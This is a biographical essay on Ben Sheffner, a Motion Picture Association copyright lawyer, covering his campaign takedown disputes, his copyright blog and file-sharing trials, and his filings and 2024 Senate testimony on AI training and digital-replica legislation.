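# Ben Sheffner: career and public work of a Motion Picture Association copyright lawyer

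## From political reporter to studio lawyer

Ben Sheffner is an American lawyer who works on copyright and free speech for the Motion Picture Association (MPA), the trade body of the major Hollywood studios, Amazon's film arm and Netflix. His title is Senior Vice President & Associate General Counsel, Law & Policy. He joined the association in 2011, after a decade working for a judge, a law firm, two media companies and a presidential campaign. Before law school he was a political reporter in Washington.

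Film studios have an odd position in the argument over AI law, because they own films and programmes that are valuable for training AI, and their visual-effects artists rely on AI tools. In a statement for a Senate forum on AI, the Motion Picture Association (2023) gave the example of rotoscoping, the slow work of altering a shot frame by frame so that live action and computer-generated images line up. Some rotoscoping software now uses AI. Studios also make films about real people, so a law on AI-made likenesses could apply to an ordinary biopic. Sheffner has put the studios' case on these matters to the Patent and Trademark Office, the Copyright Office and the White House, and in 2024 to a Senate subcommittee.

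Most of the record of his career consists of short biographies that he or his employer wrote. Silicon Flatirons' *Ben Sheffner*, a speaker's page from a technology-policy centre in Colorado, matches the Motion Picture Association's *Ben Sheffner*, a staff page, almost word for word. These biographies are good evidence of the posts he held and when, but poor evidence of his influence. For example, the MPA credits him with strategies "to create a favorable environment for the industry", which describes the aim but not how far he achieved it.

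### Journalism, law school and the studios

Sheffner graduated from Harvard College in 1993 and earned his law degree at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2000, according to *Ben Sheffner*, a Stanford Law School biography for a 2017 conference. Between the two degrees he reported for the Cook Political Report, a newsletter that analyses elections, and Roll Call, a newspaper about Congress. He covered congressional elections, campaign finance reform, the term limits movement, and the internal politics and administration of Congress. The biographies don't date these jobs, but an American law degree normally takes three years, so he probably held them between 1993 and 1997. Covering Congress was useful background for his later work arguing before it on behalf of the film industry.

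From 2000 to 2001 he was a law clerk to Judge M. Margaret McKeown of the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and so hears many of the film industry's copyright disputes. He was then an associate in the Century City office of O'Melveny & Myers, in Los Angeles, where he litigated copyright and other cases for film studios, television networks and record labels.

Sheffner then held two in-house jobs. Recent biographies mention only "in-house legal positions", but the programme for a 2009 Los Angeles bar association panel, *Intellectual Property & The Campaign*, gives his titles as Litigation Counsel in the NBC Universal Television Group and Senior Counsel, Content Protection Litigation, at Twentieth Century Fox. The programme lists Fox first and O'Melveny last, apparently in reverse chronological order, but gives no dates for the three jobs. From 2006 to 2008 he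 also co-chaired the California chapter of the Media Law Resource Center, a group for lawyers who defend the media. He worked on John McCain's presidential campaign from July to November 2008 and started a copyright blog that December. In November 2010 he told his readers that a day job had slowed his posting, but none of the official biographies dates an employer to that year.

"Content protection", the phrase in his Fox title, is the studios' term for fighting piracy. One everyday tool is the takedown notice. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a copyright owner can send an online service a notice identifying infringing material, and the service removes it to keep its legal protection from damages over what users post. If the user sends a counter-notice, the service restores the material after ten to fourteen working days unless the owner goes to court. No judge reviews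 the claim before the material comes down, which makes the procedure fast but easy to abuse.

### Three titles at the MPA

Sheffner announced his move to the association, then called the Motion Picture Association of America, in *A Blogging Hiatus* (2011). He had started as Content Protection Counsel on 28 February 2011 and expected to spend most of his time litigating anti-piracy cases for the member studios. As he described it, the job was similar to his one at Fox, except that he would represent all the member studios instead of one.

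By 2017 he was Senior Vice President & Associate General Counsel, Copyright & Legal Affairs. The description of his current work no longer mentioned litigation. He now specialised in copyright and other intellectual property policy, and ran the association's programme of amicus briefs, which outsiders to a case file to inform or persuade the court. He held the same title in 2021, when a second conference biography from Stanford Law School, also titled *Ben Sheffner*, added two duties. He was counsel to the MPA's Title Registration Bureau, where film companies register planned titles so that similar names do not confuse the public, and he managed the association's trademarks.

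Sheffner's present title, in which "Law & Policy" replaced "Copyright & Legal Affairs", was in use by the spring of 2024. It appears at the head of his letter to the Copyright Office, *Summary of Ex Parte Meeting on May 13, 2024* (Sheffner, 2024). His listed specialties now include the First Amendment. The job probably grew to cover laws about what films may show, as well as who owns them. The letter supports this interpretation because it discusses a subject that is hardly a copyright question, legislation on digital replicas, which are highly realistic computer-made likenesses or voices of people in performances they never gave.

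The closest older law is the right of publicity, a state law that lets people stop others from using their name, image, likeness or voice without permission. As Sheffner explained to the Copyright Office, it generally covers only commercial uses, meaning advertisements and merchandise. A company needs an actor's consent to print the actor's face on a T-shirt, but a director usually doesn't need consent to make a film about the actor's life, because films, books and news reports are expressive works with full First Amendment protection even when sold at a profit. A statute on replicas in films would extend beyond commercial uses, which is why the studios treat it as a speech issue. Mondo.NYC's *Ben Sheffner*, an undated biography for a panel on the subject, also lists right of publicity and trademark among his specialties.

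### What the job consists of

Sheffner works in both the legal and the government affairs departments. The May 2024 meeting gives an idea of his day-to-day work. Seven Copyright Office staff joined a video call with Sheffner, another MPA lawyer, the association's senior vice president for federal government affairs, and eleven lawyers and policy staff from six member companies. Sheffner then wrote the official summary, which set out the MPA's arguments and, at the office's request, listed six exemptions the MPA wanted in any statute on replicas. A lawyer in this position has to find wording that rival studios can all accept before proposing it to the government.

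A growing part of the work involves state legislatures. In January 2026 the association hired Andrew Elliott, a litigator from Jenner & Block, as Vice President, Content Policy Counsel. Elliott reports to Sheffner and works closely with the head of state government affairs, according to the Motion Picture Association's *MPA Hires Vice President, Content Policy Counsel to Bolster U.S. Advocacy* (2026). The new post covers state and federal bills on AI, digital replicas, privacy and minors' access to films and programmes. Sheffner welcomed Elliott's help on proposals "on a variety of subjects, particularly artificial intelligence".

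Outside law firms sign the amicus briefs, and two recent ones do not list Sheffner as counsel. Managing the programme presumably means choosing cases, hiring the firm and agreeing on the argument with the studios, though the biographies do not describe this work.

In April 2025 his old firm, O'Melveny & Myers, filed a brief for the Motion Picture Association (2025) in *Vetter v. Resnik*, a music copyright case before the Fifth Circuit. US law lets authors or their heirs terminate certain old transfers of copyright and take the rights back. The trial court had held that termination also recovers the rights abroad. The MPA relied mainly on the statute, under which termination "in no way affects" rights that arise under foreign laws. It also warned that the ruling, if it stood, could reopen the ownership of an untold number of works and unsettle long-standing contracts.

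The second brief concerns a trademark suit over *Toy Story 3*. A company that owns the mark "Lots of Hugs" sued over the film's toy bear, Lots-o'-Huggin' Bear, whose full name comes up once, twenty minutes into the film. Under a 1989 decision, *Rogers v. Grimaldi*, a film may use a trademark if the use has some artistic relevance and does not explicitly mislead. In January 2026 a federal court in California refused that protection to two Disney companies that had only distributed the film, because other Disney companies had sold merchandise of the bear. In the Motion Picture Association's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2026), Jenner & Block replied that lawyers vet a film before its release, when nobody can be sure what a sister company will sell later. The point about timing is fair, but it is weaker where a studio plans the toys along with the film,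 as studios often do.

### Filings on AI and copyright

Sheffner's own signature appears on agency filings, and the first on AI dates from January 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT. He alone signed the Motion Picture Association's comments (2020) to the Patent and Trademark Office, which had asked whether existing law could cope with AI. The association answered that it could, for the time being. It argued that AI was too new and too hard to define for special rules, and that Congress had been right in 1976 to write a copyright statute in general terms that could outlast the technology of the day.

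Much of the filing is about fair use, the rule that allows some uses of a copyrighted work without the owner's permission. Judges developed the rule, and Congress wrote it into the 1976 Act. A court weighs four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of the work the user took, and the effect on its market or value. No formula combines these factors, so similar-looking cases can come out differently. As an example, the MPA cited two Second Circuit decisions, one holding that Google's scanning of books was fair use and the other that TVEyes, a news-monitoring service that passed copyrighted broadcasts on to its customers, infringed.

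On the fourth factor, the MPA argued that the "market" for a work includes markets that are reasonably likely to develop, and named licences for AI training data as a possible one. If such a market exists, a developer who copies films without paying damages it, and the defence gets harder to win. A well-known difficulty with this argument is that an owner can describe almost any unpaid use as a lost licence fee. Much therefore depends on what counts as "reasonably likely", which the filing leaves to the courts.

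Sheffner signed two later filings with Karyn Temple, a former head of the Copyright Office, and Terrica Carrington, another MPA lawyer. The filings state the association's position, and it is impossible to tell which signatory supplied which argument.

The first is a set of reply comments that the Motion Picture Association (2023) sent to the Copyright Office in December 2023. Other parties had asked for exceptions to allow "text and data mining", the automated copying and analysis of large bodies of work. The MPA objected that these would make creators subsidise AI companies. It also opposed copyright in artistic style, arguing that copyright protects particular expression, not ideas. On disclosure, in line with the studios' two roles, it would accept a duty to keep records of training material for companies that offer AI to the public and train it on other people's unlicensed work, but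 not for a studio that trained its tools on its own films. It said labels might suit the output of public AI services, but requiring them on films would be compelled speech.

In March 2025 the Motion Picture Association (2025) repeated its main position in comments on the White House's AI Action Plan. It said that copyright law needed no new legislation, and that it was wrong to claim either that training AI is always fair use or that it never is. By then there were more than three dozen lawsuits on the question around the world, up from about a dozen the association had counted in November 2023, and it was still content to let judges decide them one at a time. It also rejected compulsory licensing, which legally requires owners to license their works, and promised that its members would "vigorously oppose" such a system for films.

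Waiting for the courts suits companies that own valuable libraries and can afford to sue. It suits small creators less well, because a case-by-case rule mainly helps those who can bring a case. On digital replicas, however, the same filing endorsed the 2024 NO FAKES Act, a bill to create a new federal right over replicas of a person's voice and likeness.

### Law reform

Sheffner has also worked on two projects outside the association. One is the American Law Institute's restatement of copyright law, for which he has been an Adviser. The institute is made up of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Its Restatements systematically summarise a field of law, and courts often cite them, though they are not binding. Advisers comment on drafts that others write and approve. The Motion Picture Association describes his role in the present tense and Mondo.NYC in the past, so it may have ended.

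The other project was a model law against SLAPPs, or strategic lawsuits against public participation, which are suits that burden a speaker with legal costs. An anti-SLAPP statute lets the defendant ask for dismissal before the expensive stages of a case, and the claim survives only if the plaintiff shows it has some merit. Sheffner took part in the committee that drafted the model law for the Uniform Law Commission, which writes statutes for states to adopt. The commission issued it in 2020.

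Film-makers have an interest in anti-SLAPP laws because people who recognise themselves on screen sometimes sue. In *Sarver v. Chartier* (2016), a soldier sued over *The Hurt Locker*, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal under California's anti-SLAPP statute. In February 2009, Sheffner had sat on the bar association panel that discussed an anti-SLAPP motion in the singer Jackson Browne's suit against John McCain over a song in a campaign video.

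## Campaign lawyer and copyright blogger, 2008 to 2011

Sheffner was special counsel to John McCain's presidential campaign in 2008 and handled its copyright, trademark and other intellectual property questions, according to a biography on his blog, Copyrights and Campaigns (2010). At Fox he had fought piracy for a copyright owner, but now he was on the other side, as television networks used copyright law against the campaign's advertisements.

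### The YouTube takedowns

Campaign videos often use a few seconds of television news. *Campaign Takedown Troubles* (2010), a report by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an internet-policy group, describes four McCain campaign videos that YouTube removed after networks sent takedown notices. "Lipstick" ended with about seven seconds of the CBS anchor Katie Couric talking about sexism in American life. "Nothing New" used about seven seconds of a Fox News reporter's voice, and "ACORN" showed a Fox graphic for about six seconds. "Folks" included a brief clip of Barack Obama from an interview with the Christian Broadcasting Network.

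The networks seem to have worried mostly about their reputations. CBS said that it endorsed no candidate and that any advertisement suggesting otherwise was misleading. Fox told the campaign it was "highly inappropriate" to use a non-partisan correspondent. Copyright does not protect a broadcaster's reputation for neutrality, and CDT considered all four videos straightforward fair use. The clips were short and mostly factual, and the campaign used them to make a political argument. They can't have cost the networks much, since an attack ad is not a substitute for a newscast.

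The campaign sent counter-notices for "Folks" and "ACORN", and YouTube eventually restored both. But the statutory wait is 10 to 14 business days, and by then a campaign advertisement about current news has lost most of its value.

On 13 October, about three weeks before the vote, the campaign's general counsel, Trevor Potter, wrote to YouTube to complain that networks were silencing political speech over clips of "fewer than ten seconds". He asked the company to review notices against candidates and campaigns before removing anything. Potter signed the letter, but Sheffner later said "we wrote" it, so Sheffner probably helped write it.

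YouTube (2008) refused the next day. Its chief counsel, Zahavah Levine, replied that the company received far too many notices to review each one, and that even judges disagree about fair use. Reviewing only candidates' videos would reduce the work, but YouTube still wouldn't know who owned the footage or had permission to use it. Levine also didn't want to favour politicians over other users, such as human rights movements abroad. She advised the campaign to send counter-notices, publicise the abuse, and sue under section 512(f) of the copyright statute, which allows damages for knowingly false notices.

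The point about ownership was weak in this dispute, because the campaign was claiming fair use of footage that plainly belonged to the networks. The point about favouritism was stronger, and others made it more sharply. Citizen Media Law Project's *Copyright, Politics, and McCain's Request for Special Treatment* collects several reactions. Wendy Seltzer, a specialist in takedown law, wrote that politicians should not be exempt from the effects of their own laws. Paul Alan Levy of Public Citizen, a consumer group, argued that Congress should change the law itself, because he thought it gave copyright owners too much power at the expense of free speech.

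Several public-interest groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights organisation, proposed that YouTube's staff review every user's counter-notice and restore the video at once if the original complaint had no basis. TV Technology's *McCain Camp Fights YouTube Takedown Notices From Networks* reported their argument that, with the election two weeks away, the statutory wait harmed voters as well as candidates. This proposal was better than the campaign's because a blogger would get the same review as a senator, and the work was manageable because few users send counter-notices.

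In a post of 30 December on Copyrights and Campaigns (2008), Sheffner responded to YouTube's brief removal of some Israeli military videos. He wrote that the best way to get rid of a YouTube video you dislike is to claim that it infringes your copyright, because YouTube will remove it almost immediately even if the claim is "totally bogus". He wondered why Hamas didn't send takedown notices, since suicide bombers were unlikely to fear a suit under section 512(f).

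He held to this view when the victims were Democrats. In October 2010 the Ohio Democratic Party posted a video that used short clips from an actor's films to show that he had played the "steelworker" in a Republican advertisement. A small film company had YouTube take the video down. Sheffner sided with the EFF and urged YouTube to restore it, which YouTube did on its own initiative by the next morning. He conceded that YouTube would lose its statutory protection for that one video, but argued that it didn't need protection against a claim that would almost certainly fail.

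### Songs at rallies and songs in videos

Musicians complained about the McCain campaign as well. In 2010 the news site Talking Points Memo compared the campaign to LimeWire, a file-sharing service that a court had recently held liable for inducing mass infringement. Sheffner replied on Copyrights and Campaigns that the site had confused two uses of music.

Playing a song at a rally is a public performance. Most songwriters license their performance rights through ASCAP or BMI, two collecting societies whose blanket licences let the buyer play any of millions of songs without asking the artist. The McCain campaign bought licences from both societies in 2007. Van Halen, Heart and John Mellencamp could still object in the press, but Sheffner said they had no valid legal claim. Putting a song in a video also involves copying it, which a performance licence doesn't cover. The video's maker normally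 needs permission from the music publisher, and from the record label too if the video uses the original recording.

The explanation is right about copyright, but a musician may have other complaints, such as a false suggestion of endorsement. On 4 August 2008 the Ohio Republican Party posted an 80-second video mocking Obama's advice that drivers could save petrol by inflating their tyres properly. About 50 seconds in, it played Jackson Browne's "Running on Empty", which the party had bought on iTunes. The party took the video off YouTube two days later, after a letter from Browne's lawyer. On 14 August Browne sued the state party, the Republican National Committee and McCain personally. He alleged copyright infringement, but also false endorsement under the Lanham Act (the federal trademark statute) and a violation of his right of publicity in California.

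In February 2009 the court refused to dismiss the copyright and Lanham Act claims against McCain and the national committee, as Sheffner reported in *Court declines to dismiss Jackson Browne's suit against John McCain* (2009). It did dismiss the Ohio party, which had made the video, because a California court had no jurisdiction over the party. McCain remained a defendant, although his lawyer said he had played no part in the video.

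The national committee had also filed the anti-SLAPP motion that Sheffner's bar association panel discussed that month. In *Jackson Browne v. John McCain, et al* (2009), Judge Gary Klausner accepted that the publicity claim arose from speech on a public issue. But Browne had to show only a possibility of winning, and Klausner thought he had. A famous singer's voice can count as part of his identity, and California's common-law right covers taking that identity for one's own advantage "commercially or otherwise". The committee argued that the election was a matter of public interest, but Klausner replied that this interest did not extend to its use of Browne's song. The ruling was preliminary, but it let a publicity claim proceed against a political video, when such claims usually concern advertisements and merchandise.

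The parties settled in July 2009, so no court decided whether the use was fair. The settlement included an apology to Browne and financial terms that UPI (2009) reported were confidential. According to MediaPost's *John McCain Apologizes To Jackson Browne, Settles Dispute Over 'Running On Empty'*, the defendants said McCain had not known about the video, and they promised to obtain licences "where appropriate" in future.

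### Parody and satire in *Henley v. DeVore*

Another musician's suit did lead to a ruling on fair use. Chuck DeVore, a Republican running for the Senate in California, rewrote the lyrics of two songs that Don Henley of the Eagles had recorded as a solo artist. "The Boys of Summer" became "The Hope of November", about disappointed Obama supporters. "All She Wants to Do Is Dance" became "All She Wants to Do Is Tax", an attack on Senator Barbara Boxer. Henley had YouTube remove the "November" video in April 2009. After DeVore sent a counter-notice and posted the "Tax" video, Henley and his fellow songwriters sued.

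DeVore's main defence was parody. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), the Supreme Court distinguished between parody, which makes fun of the work it borrows from, and satire, which uses the work to make fun of something else. A parodist has to copy some of the original for the audience to get the joke, while a satirist could write something new and so needs a better reason for copying.

In June 2010 Judge James Selna rejected the defence in *Don Henley, et al. v. Charles S. Devore, et al* (2010). "Tax" was simple because it attacked Boxer and her policies, not the song or its writers. "November" was harder because DeVore said it mocked Henley as an Obama supporter, and trial courts disagreed about whether mocking a work's author counts as parody. Selna had some sympathy for the idea, since the obvious way to evoke a musician is through his music. He left the question open because "November"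 borrowed too much of the song for a "slight jab" at Henley.

The EFF thought the ruling badly wrong. Campaign speech gets the strongest First Amendment protection, yet the court counted the videos as commercial because DeVore used them to seek publicity and donations. The EFF also doubted that the videos did any harm, since nobody shopping for "The Boys of Summer" would settle for DeVore's version. That is surely true of sales, but it is less clear for licensing, which also worried the court, because advertisers may avoid a song that people associate with a politician. The EFF also complained that DeVore had to prove the absence of harm, but fair use is a defence, which the defendant normally has to prove.

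Sheffner posted the court's draft decision in *Tentative ruling favors Henley over DeVore on copyright claims, rejecting 'parody' argument* (2010) and noted that DeVore was set to win on the false endorsement claim. When the parties settled that August for an apology and an undisclosed sum, he interviewed Henley, who called the result "a moral victory". Sheffner then used the ruling to judge other campaigns. When a New Hampshire Republican put more than a minute of Bananarama's "Cruel Summer" in a video and labelled it a parody, Sheffner wrote that DeVore's parody claim had been much more plausible and had still lost.

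He was more generous to campaigns that used news footage. In September 2010 Fox News sued the Senate campaign of Robin Carnahan, a Missouri Democrat, over an advertisement based on an old interview with her opponent. Sheffner hadn't seen the advertisement when he first wrote about the suit, but he was sceptical of the copyright claim, partly because it relied on damage to Fox's reputation. He also cited two older decisions holding that a campaign advertisement is not commercial just because it may bring in donations. Selna had taken nearly the opposite view three months earlier. Still, it is reasonable to distinguish the cases, because a news clip is often the evidence for what an advertisement says, whereas a hit song mostly makes it more enjoyable to watch.

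Sheffner noted that individual songwriters had brought all three of the recent suits he knew of over campaign music: Browne, Henley and David Byrne. He wrote that publishers and labels just wanted the campaign to stop using the music, but that artists with strong political views "tend to demand a pound of flesh".

### A blog for copyright owners

Sheffner had started Copyrights and Campaigns on 28 December 2008, less than two months after the election. He promised analysis from a "reasonable pro-copyright-owner perspective", with an emphasis on politics. He complained that blogs arguing that copyright was too strong were "a dime a dozen", while anyone looking for the owners' side had to read their legal briefs. The blog carried a notice that it was personal and didn't necessarily represent the views of his clients or employers.

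The posts were partisan and often funny. He called his opponents "the copyleft", though a reader objected that the word properly describes a kind of licence. He also corrected other journalists. When CNET reported that the record industry's trade association had lost an appeal in a file-sharing case, he pointed out that there had been no appeal and that the association wasn't a party. The *ABA Journal*, the American Bar Association's magazine, named the blog among its top 100 legal blogs in 2009 and 2010. By 2010 he was also writing a legal column for *Billboard*, on questions such as whether a line in Katy Perry's "California Gurls" infringed the Beach Boys' "California Girls". CDT, no ally of the broadcasters, called the blog a "particularly useful" source for its report on takedowns, which is perhaps the best evidence of the blog's quality.

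One of his early themes was that film studios need limits on copyright too. In *SDNY Tilts in Favor of De Minimis Defense in Pinball Copyright Case*, he welcomed a ruling for Paramount, which a pinball distributor had sued because one of its machines stood in the background of a three-and-a-half-minute scene in *What Women Want*. The judge dismissed the suit because the copying was too trivial to matter. Sheffner wrote that studios and record companies are "extremely frequent copyright defendants", and so have a strong interest in fair use and similar defences. The argument is sound, but it gives studios a reason to defend the exceptions they use when making films, not necessarily those that matter to people who copy films at home.

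### The file-sharing trials

Much of the blog concerned the record labels' suits against people who shared music online. Nearly all the defendants settled. Jammie Thomas-Rasset of Minnesota was the first to go to trial, and three successive juries ordered her to pay $222,000, $1.92 million and $1.5 million for 24 songs. The judge threw out the first verdict because he had wrongly told the jury that making songs available was enough to infringe. Sheffner disclosed that at Fox he had played a minor role in an MPAA amicus brief defending that instruction. The judge cut the second award to $54,000, which the labels refused, leading to the third trial. In 2012 an appeals court restored the original $222,000.

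Sheffner next covered the trial of Joel Tenenbaum, a physics graduate student at Boston University. He travelled to Boston in July 2009 to report on it daily for the technology site Ars Technica, as he announced in *Covering the Joel Tenenbaum trial* (2009). Tenenbaum's lawyer, the Harvard professor Charles Nesson, had hoped to argue fair use, but Judge Nancy Gertner ruled that out in an order e-mailed at 1:37 a.m. on the day the trial began. She reasoned that the defence would have protected anyone who downloaded songs for private enjoyment.

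Sheffner, a former reporter, described the second day of the trial in a detailed dispatch reposted on Copyrights and Campaigns. Nesson crumbled a Styrofoam box to show the jury how albums had broken up into songs. The labels' investigator testified that an account on the KaZaA network was sharing 816 files, but admitted he couldn't detect transfers to other users. Tenenbaum's father recalled that when he warned his son in 2002 that he might be sued, his son answered, "You only get sued if you do it a lot."

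Tenenbaum admitted on the stand that he had downloaded and shared the 30 songs in the case, which left the jury to decide what he owed. Copyright owners can choose statutory damages, which don't require them to prove the amount of their loss. These damages range from $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement is wilful, according to WBUR's *Jury Orders Student To Pay $675,000 For Illegally Downloading Music* (2009). The jury found that Tenenbaum had acted wilfully and awarded $22,500 per song, a total of $675,000, which Sheffner reported in *Oy Tenenbaum! RIAA wins $675,000, or $22,500 per song* (2009).

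In July 2010 Gertner reduced the award to $67,500, holding that the original sum violated the Constitution's guarantee of due process. She relied on cases in which the Supreme Court had struck down excessive punitive damages against companies. In *Court slashes Tenenbaum award by 90% on constitutional grounds* (2010), Sheffner quoted her statement that due process "also protects ordinary people like Joel Tenenbaum". Judges usually reduce awards by a procedure called remittitur, which lets the plaintiff refuse the lower sum and have a new trial. Gertner did not use it because she wanted to avoid the cycle of verdicts and reductions under way in Minnesota.

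Sheffner thought Gertner had no authority to reduce the award. He told CNET that he wasn't "entirely comfortable" with $675,000 as a matter of policy, but that Congress had the power to set the range, as Sandoval (2010) reported in *A copyright ruling no one can like*. He developed the argument in *Due Process Limits on Statutory Civil Damages* (2010), a paper for the Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group. By then he was a lawyer at NBC Universal, which had its own interest in strong remedies. Sheffner compared Gertner's reasoning to pounding a square peg into a round hole, in extracts that Lammi (2010) published in *Deploying Punitive Damages Jurisprudence to Limit High Compensatory Damages*. He predicted that the Supreme Court would defer to Congress.

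The labels made the same argument on appeal, and Sheffner praised their brief. Punitive damages are limited partly because a jury could otherwise choose any amount, and the defendant would have no warning of it. Congress has published the range for statutory damages in advance, but the maximum is 200 times the minimum, so the range gives little warning to someone sharing songs at home.

Gertner's supporters focused on the size of the award. The EFF noted that she had called it "unprecedented and oppressive" and considered even the reduced sum more than she might have chosen herself. Public Knowledge, another digital-rights group, similarly said that the $67,500 reflected her deference to Congress. Sheffner replied that Tenenbaum could have settled long before for $4,000. That reflects on Tenenbaum's judgement but does little to show whether $22,500 per song is fair.

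The labels eventually won. In September 2011 the First Circuit restored the full award because, as Techdirt's *District Court* explained, Gertner should have tried remittitur before reaching the constitutional question. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and in August 2012 a new trial judge found the $675,000 award constitutional. The First Circuit agreed in June 2013 (Van Allen, 2013). Sheffner was right about the result, though he had predicted the justices' vote on a question they never took up.

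Ben Sheffner published his last blog post a week after he joined the MPAA in 2011. He explained that he was stopping because a litigator who comments publicly on piracy cases risks revealing confidential information or contradicting a client, problems he found "simply too dicey to worry about day-to-day". He left the old posts online and recommended that readers follow Copyhype, a newer blog by Terry Hart.

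## His 2024 Senate testimony on AI digital replicas

On 30 April 2024 Sheffner testified to a Senate subcommittee about how Congress should legislate on digital replicas. He spoke for the Motion Picture Association and its member studios, so the arguments are theirs, unlike those on his blog.

The hearing was about the NO FAKES Act, then a discussion draft that Senators Chris Coons, Marsha Blackburn, Amy Klobuchar and Thom Tillis had released in October 2023. Under the draft, anyone, famous or not, could sue over a digital replica they had not authorised, and the right would last for 70 years after death. The maker of a replica would be liable regardless of intent, but a website that carried it would be liable only if it knew the person had not agreed.

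Coons chaired the hearing. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *The NO FAKES Act* (2024) lists six witnesses. Three of them wanted a strong new right: Tahliah Debrett Barnett, the singer known as FKA twigs; Robert Kyncl, chief executive of Warner Music Group; and Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, chief negotiator of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. The union had struck against the studios for nearly four months in 2023, partly over AI. Graham Davies represented the music streaming services. Lisa Ramsey, a law professor at the University of San Diego, came to discuss free speech. She agreed with much of Sheffner's constitutional argument, and her agreement counts in its favour because she did not represent a studio.

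### The constitutional argument

Sheffner asked Congress to check whether existing law covered the harm from a digital replica before writing new law. In *Testimony of Benjamin S. Sheffner* (2024), he cited an AI-made Tom Hanks in an advertisement for a dental plan. State right of publicity law and the Lanham Act already prohibit such fake endorsements. A replica that tells damaging lies about someone may be defamatory, and a fake chief executive who lies about a company's results to move its share price may be committing securities fraud. Sheffner preferred separate, narrow statutes for pornographic and election deepfakes.

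Crabtree-Ireland gave a counterexample in *Written Testimony of Duncan Crabtree-Ireland* (2024). While union members were voting on the contract that followed the strike, someone posted a deepfake of him urging them to reject it. The caption disclosed the fake in small print, but he said many members missed the disclosure. None of Sheffner's examples fits this case well. The video advertised nothing, and it is doubtful that portraying him as opposing a contract would count as defamatory. The right Sheffner went on to propose covers only performers' work, so the MPA's proposals left this gap open.

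His main objection was constitutional. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a law is presumptively unconstitutional if it applies to speech because of its topic or message. Such a law survives only if the government proves that it serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to that interest, a test called strict scrutiny. Sheffner argued that a law against depicting a particular person without consent regulates content in this sense. The Ninth Circuit had said the same of California's right of publicity law in *Sarver*, the *Hurt Locker* case.

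Ramsey (2024), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, agreed that strict scrutiny would normally apply to films, songs and news. She noted that the Supreme Court has declined to apply heightened scrutiny to copyright statutes, so supporters of a replica right might hope for the same treatment if Congress calls it intellectual property. But she thought the copyright cases were special, because copyright leaves ideas and facts free to use and has a broad fair use defence.

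Crabtree-Ireland wanted courts to balance both sides' interests case by case. Under one common test, a defendant wins by transforming the person into something new, such as a space reporter with hot pink hair in a video game, but loses if the game shows a college footballer playing college football. He also argued that performers have their own free speech interest in not having to voice opinions they reject. This point is morally strong, but the First Amendment restrains governments, not private people with voice-cloning software, so in court it would work better as evidence of a compelling interest than as a competing constitutional right. The union has kept to its position, and its general counsel, Bennett, defended a later version of the bill in *The NO FAKES Act is urgent, carefully crafted and constitutionally sound* (2026).

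Sheffner accepted that protecting the livelihoods of living performers might be a compelling interest, and he said courts might uphold a law that stopped producers from replacing these performers with replicas. He saw no such interest in restricting stories about public figures.

Even a law with a good purpose can fail under the overbreadth doctrine if it covers too much protected speech. Sheffner's main example was *United States v. Stevens* (2010). Congress had passed a statute in 1999 against videos of animal cruelty made for sexual fetishists, but the wording also covered photographs in hunting magazines. The Supreme Court struck the statute down instead of leaving judges to separate lawful pictures from unlawful ones case by case. Sheffner warned that performers would gain little from a replica law if courts struck it down for the same reason.

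Ramsey also considered the draft overbroad because it used a single cause of action against deception, sexual deepfakes and lost work, although these harms call for different defences. For example, a disclaimer may cure a deception, but it doesn't help the victim of a pornographic fake. She recommended a separate cause of action for each harm.

### What the MPA asked for

Sheffner wanted five things in any statute:

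- The right should cover only replicas that replace a living professional performer in the kind of work the performer does for a living, and that are likely to make the public believe the performer took part.
- A "digital replica" should mean a new computer-made performance "so realistic that a reasonable observer would believe" it was the person's own.
- There should be fixed exemptions for parody, criticism, documentaries, biopics (however fictionalised), works of political, educational or news value, and incidental uses.
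- The right should end at death.
- The federal law should override state laws on replicas in expressive works, but not state laws on advertising and merchandise.

The definition's wording comes from his written answers of 21 May, *Responses by Ben Sheffner to Questions from Senator Thom Tillis* (2024), and follows statutes in New York and Louisiana.

Sheffner's right depends on deception. It would make "Heart on My Sleeve", a 2023 song with AI imitations of Drake and The Weeknd, unlawful, because both men are living professional singers and listeners could easily take the recording for theirs. But a clear "AI-made" label might make the song lawful. According to Iyer (2024), in *Transcript*, Kyncl told the senators that streaming services pay out of a fixed pool of revenue, so fake songs take money from real ones. This happens even when listeners know the songs are fake. Under the draft, a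 disclaimer was no defence. Ramsey suggested a performers' right against replicas that substitute for a living person's usual work, which fits the interest in protecting livelihoods better than a test of deception.

President Kennedy's scene in *Forrest Gump* fails nearly every condition. Kennedy had been dead for three decades when the film came out in 1994, he wasn't a performer, and few viewers can have believed he had really met Tom Hanks. The film was less safe under the draft bill, because the right would still have covered Kennedy and the relevant exemption was for documentaries, docudramas and historical or biographical works. A comedy about an invented man may not be any of these, so the MPA wanted to exempt any depiction of a person as himself, however fictional. Jennifer Rothman, a leading scholar of publicity rights, also supported an exemption for limited uses like this one in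 *Senate Holds Hearing on Ways to Improve Draft Digital Replica Bill* (2024).

A caricature of Bono on *The Simpsons* isn't a replica, since nobody would mistake it for footage of him. Sheffner said the same of tribute bands, and Ramsey wanted Elvis impersonators to be safe too. But a photorealistic fake of Bono in a comedy sketch would meet the definition, and its makers would probably need the parody exemption.

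A studio might also use a realistic digital replica to cast a dead actor in a new fictional role. The exemption for depicting people as themselves wouldn't apply, because the actor would be playing someone else. Sheffner said a studio would need consent to do this with a living actor, but his proposal wouldn't require it for a dead one.

Sheffner argued that the right should end at death because the dead no longer need to earn a living. Their heirs may want the money, but he didn't consider that a government interest, let alone a compelling one. He added that American law has never allowed suits for defaming the dead. Crabtree-Ireland and Kyncl wanted the right to last forever, and Crabtree-Ireland found it "shocking" that anyone would let it lapse at death for the benefit of large companies. Ramsey thought a performers' right should end at death, but at the hearing she was open to longer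 protection against deceptive or sexually explicit replicas.

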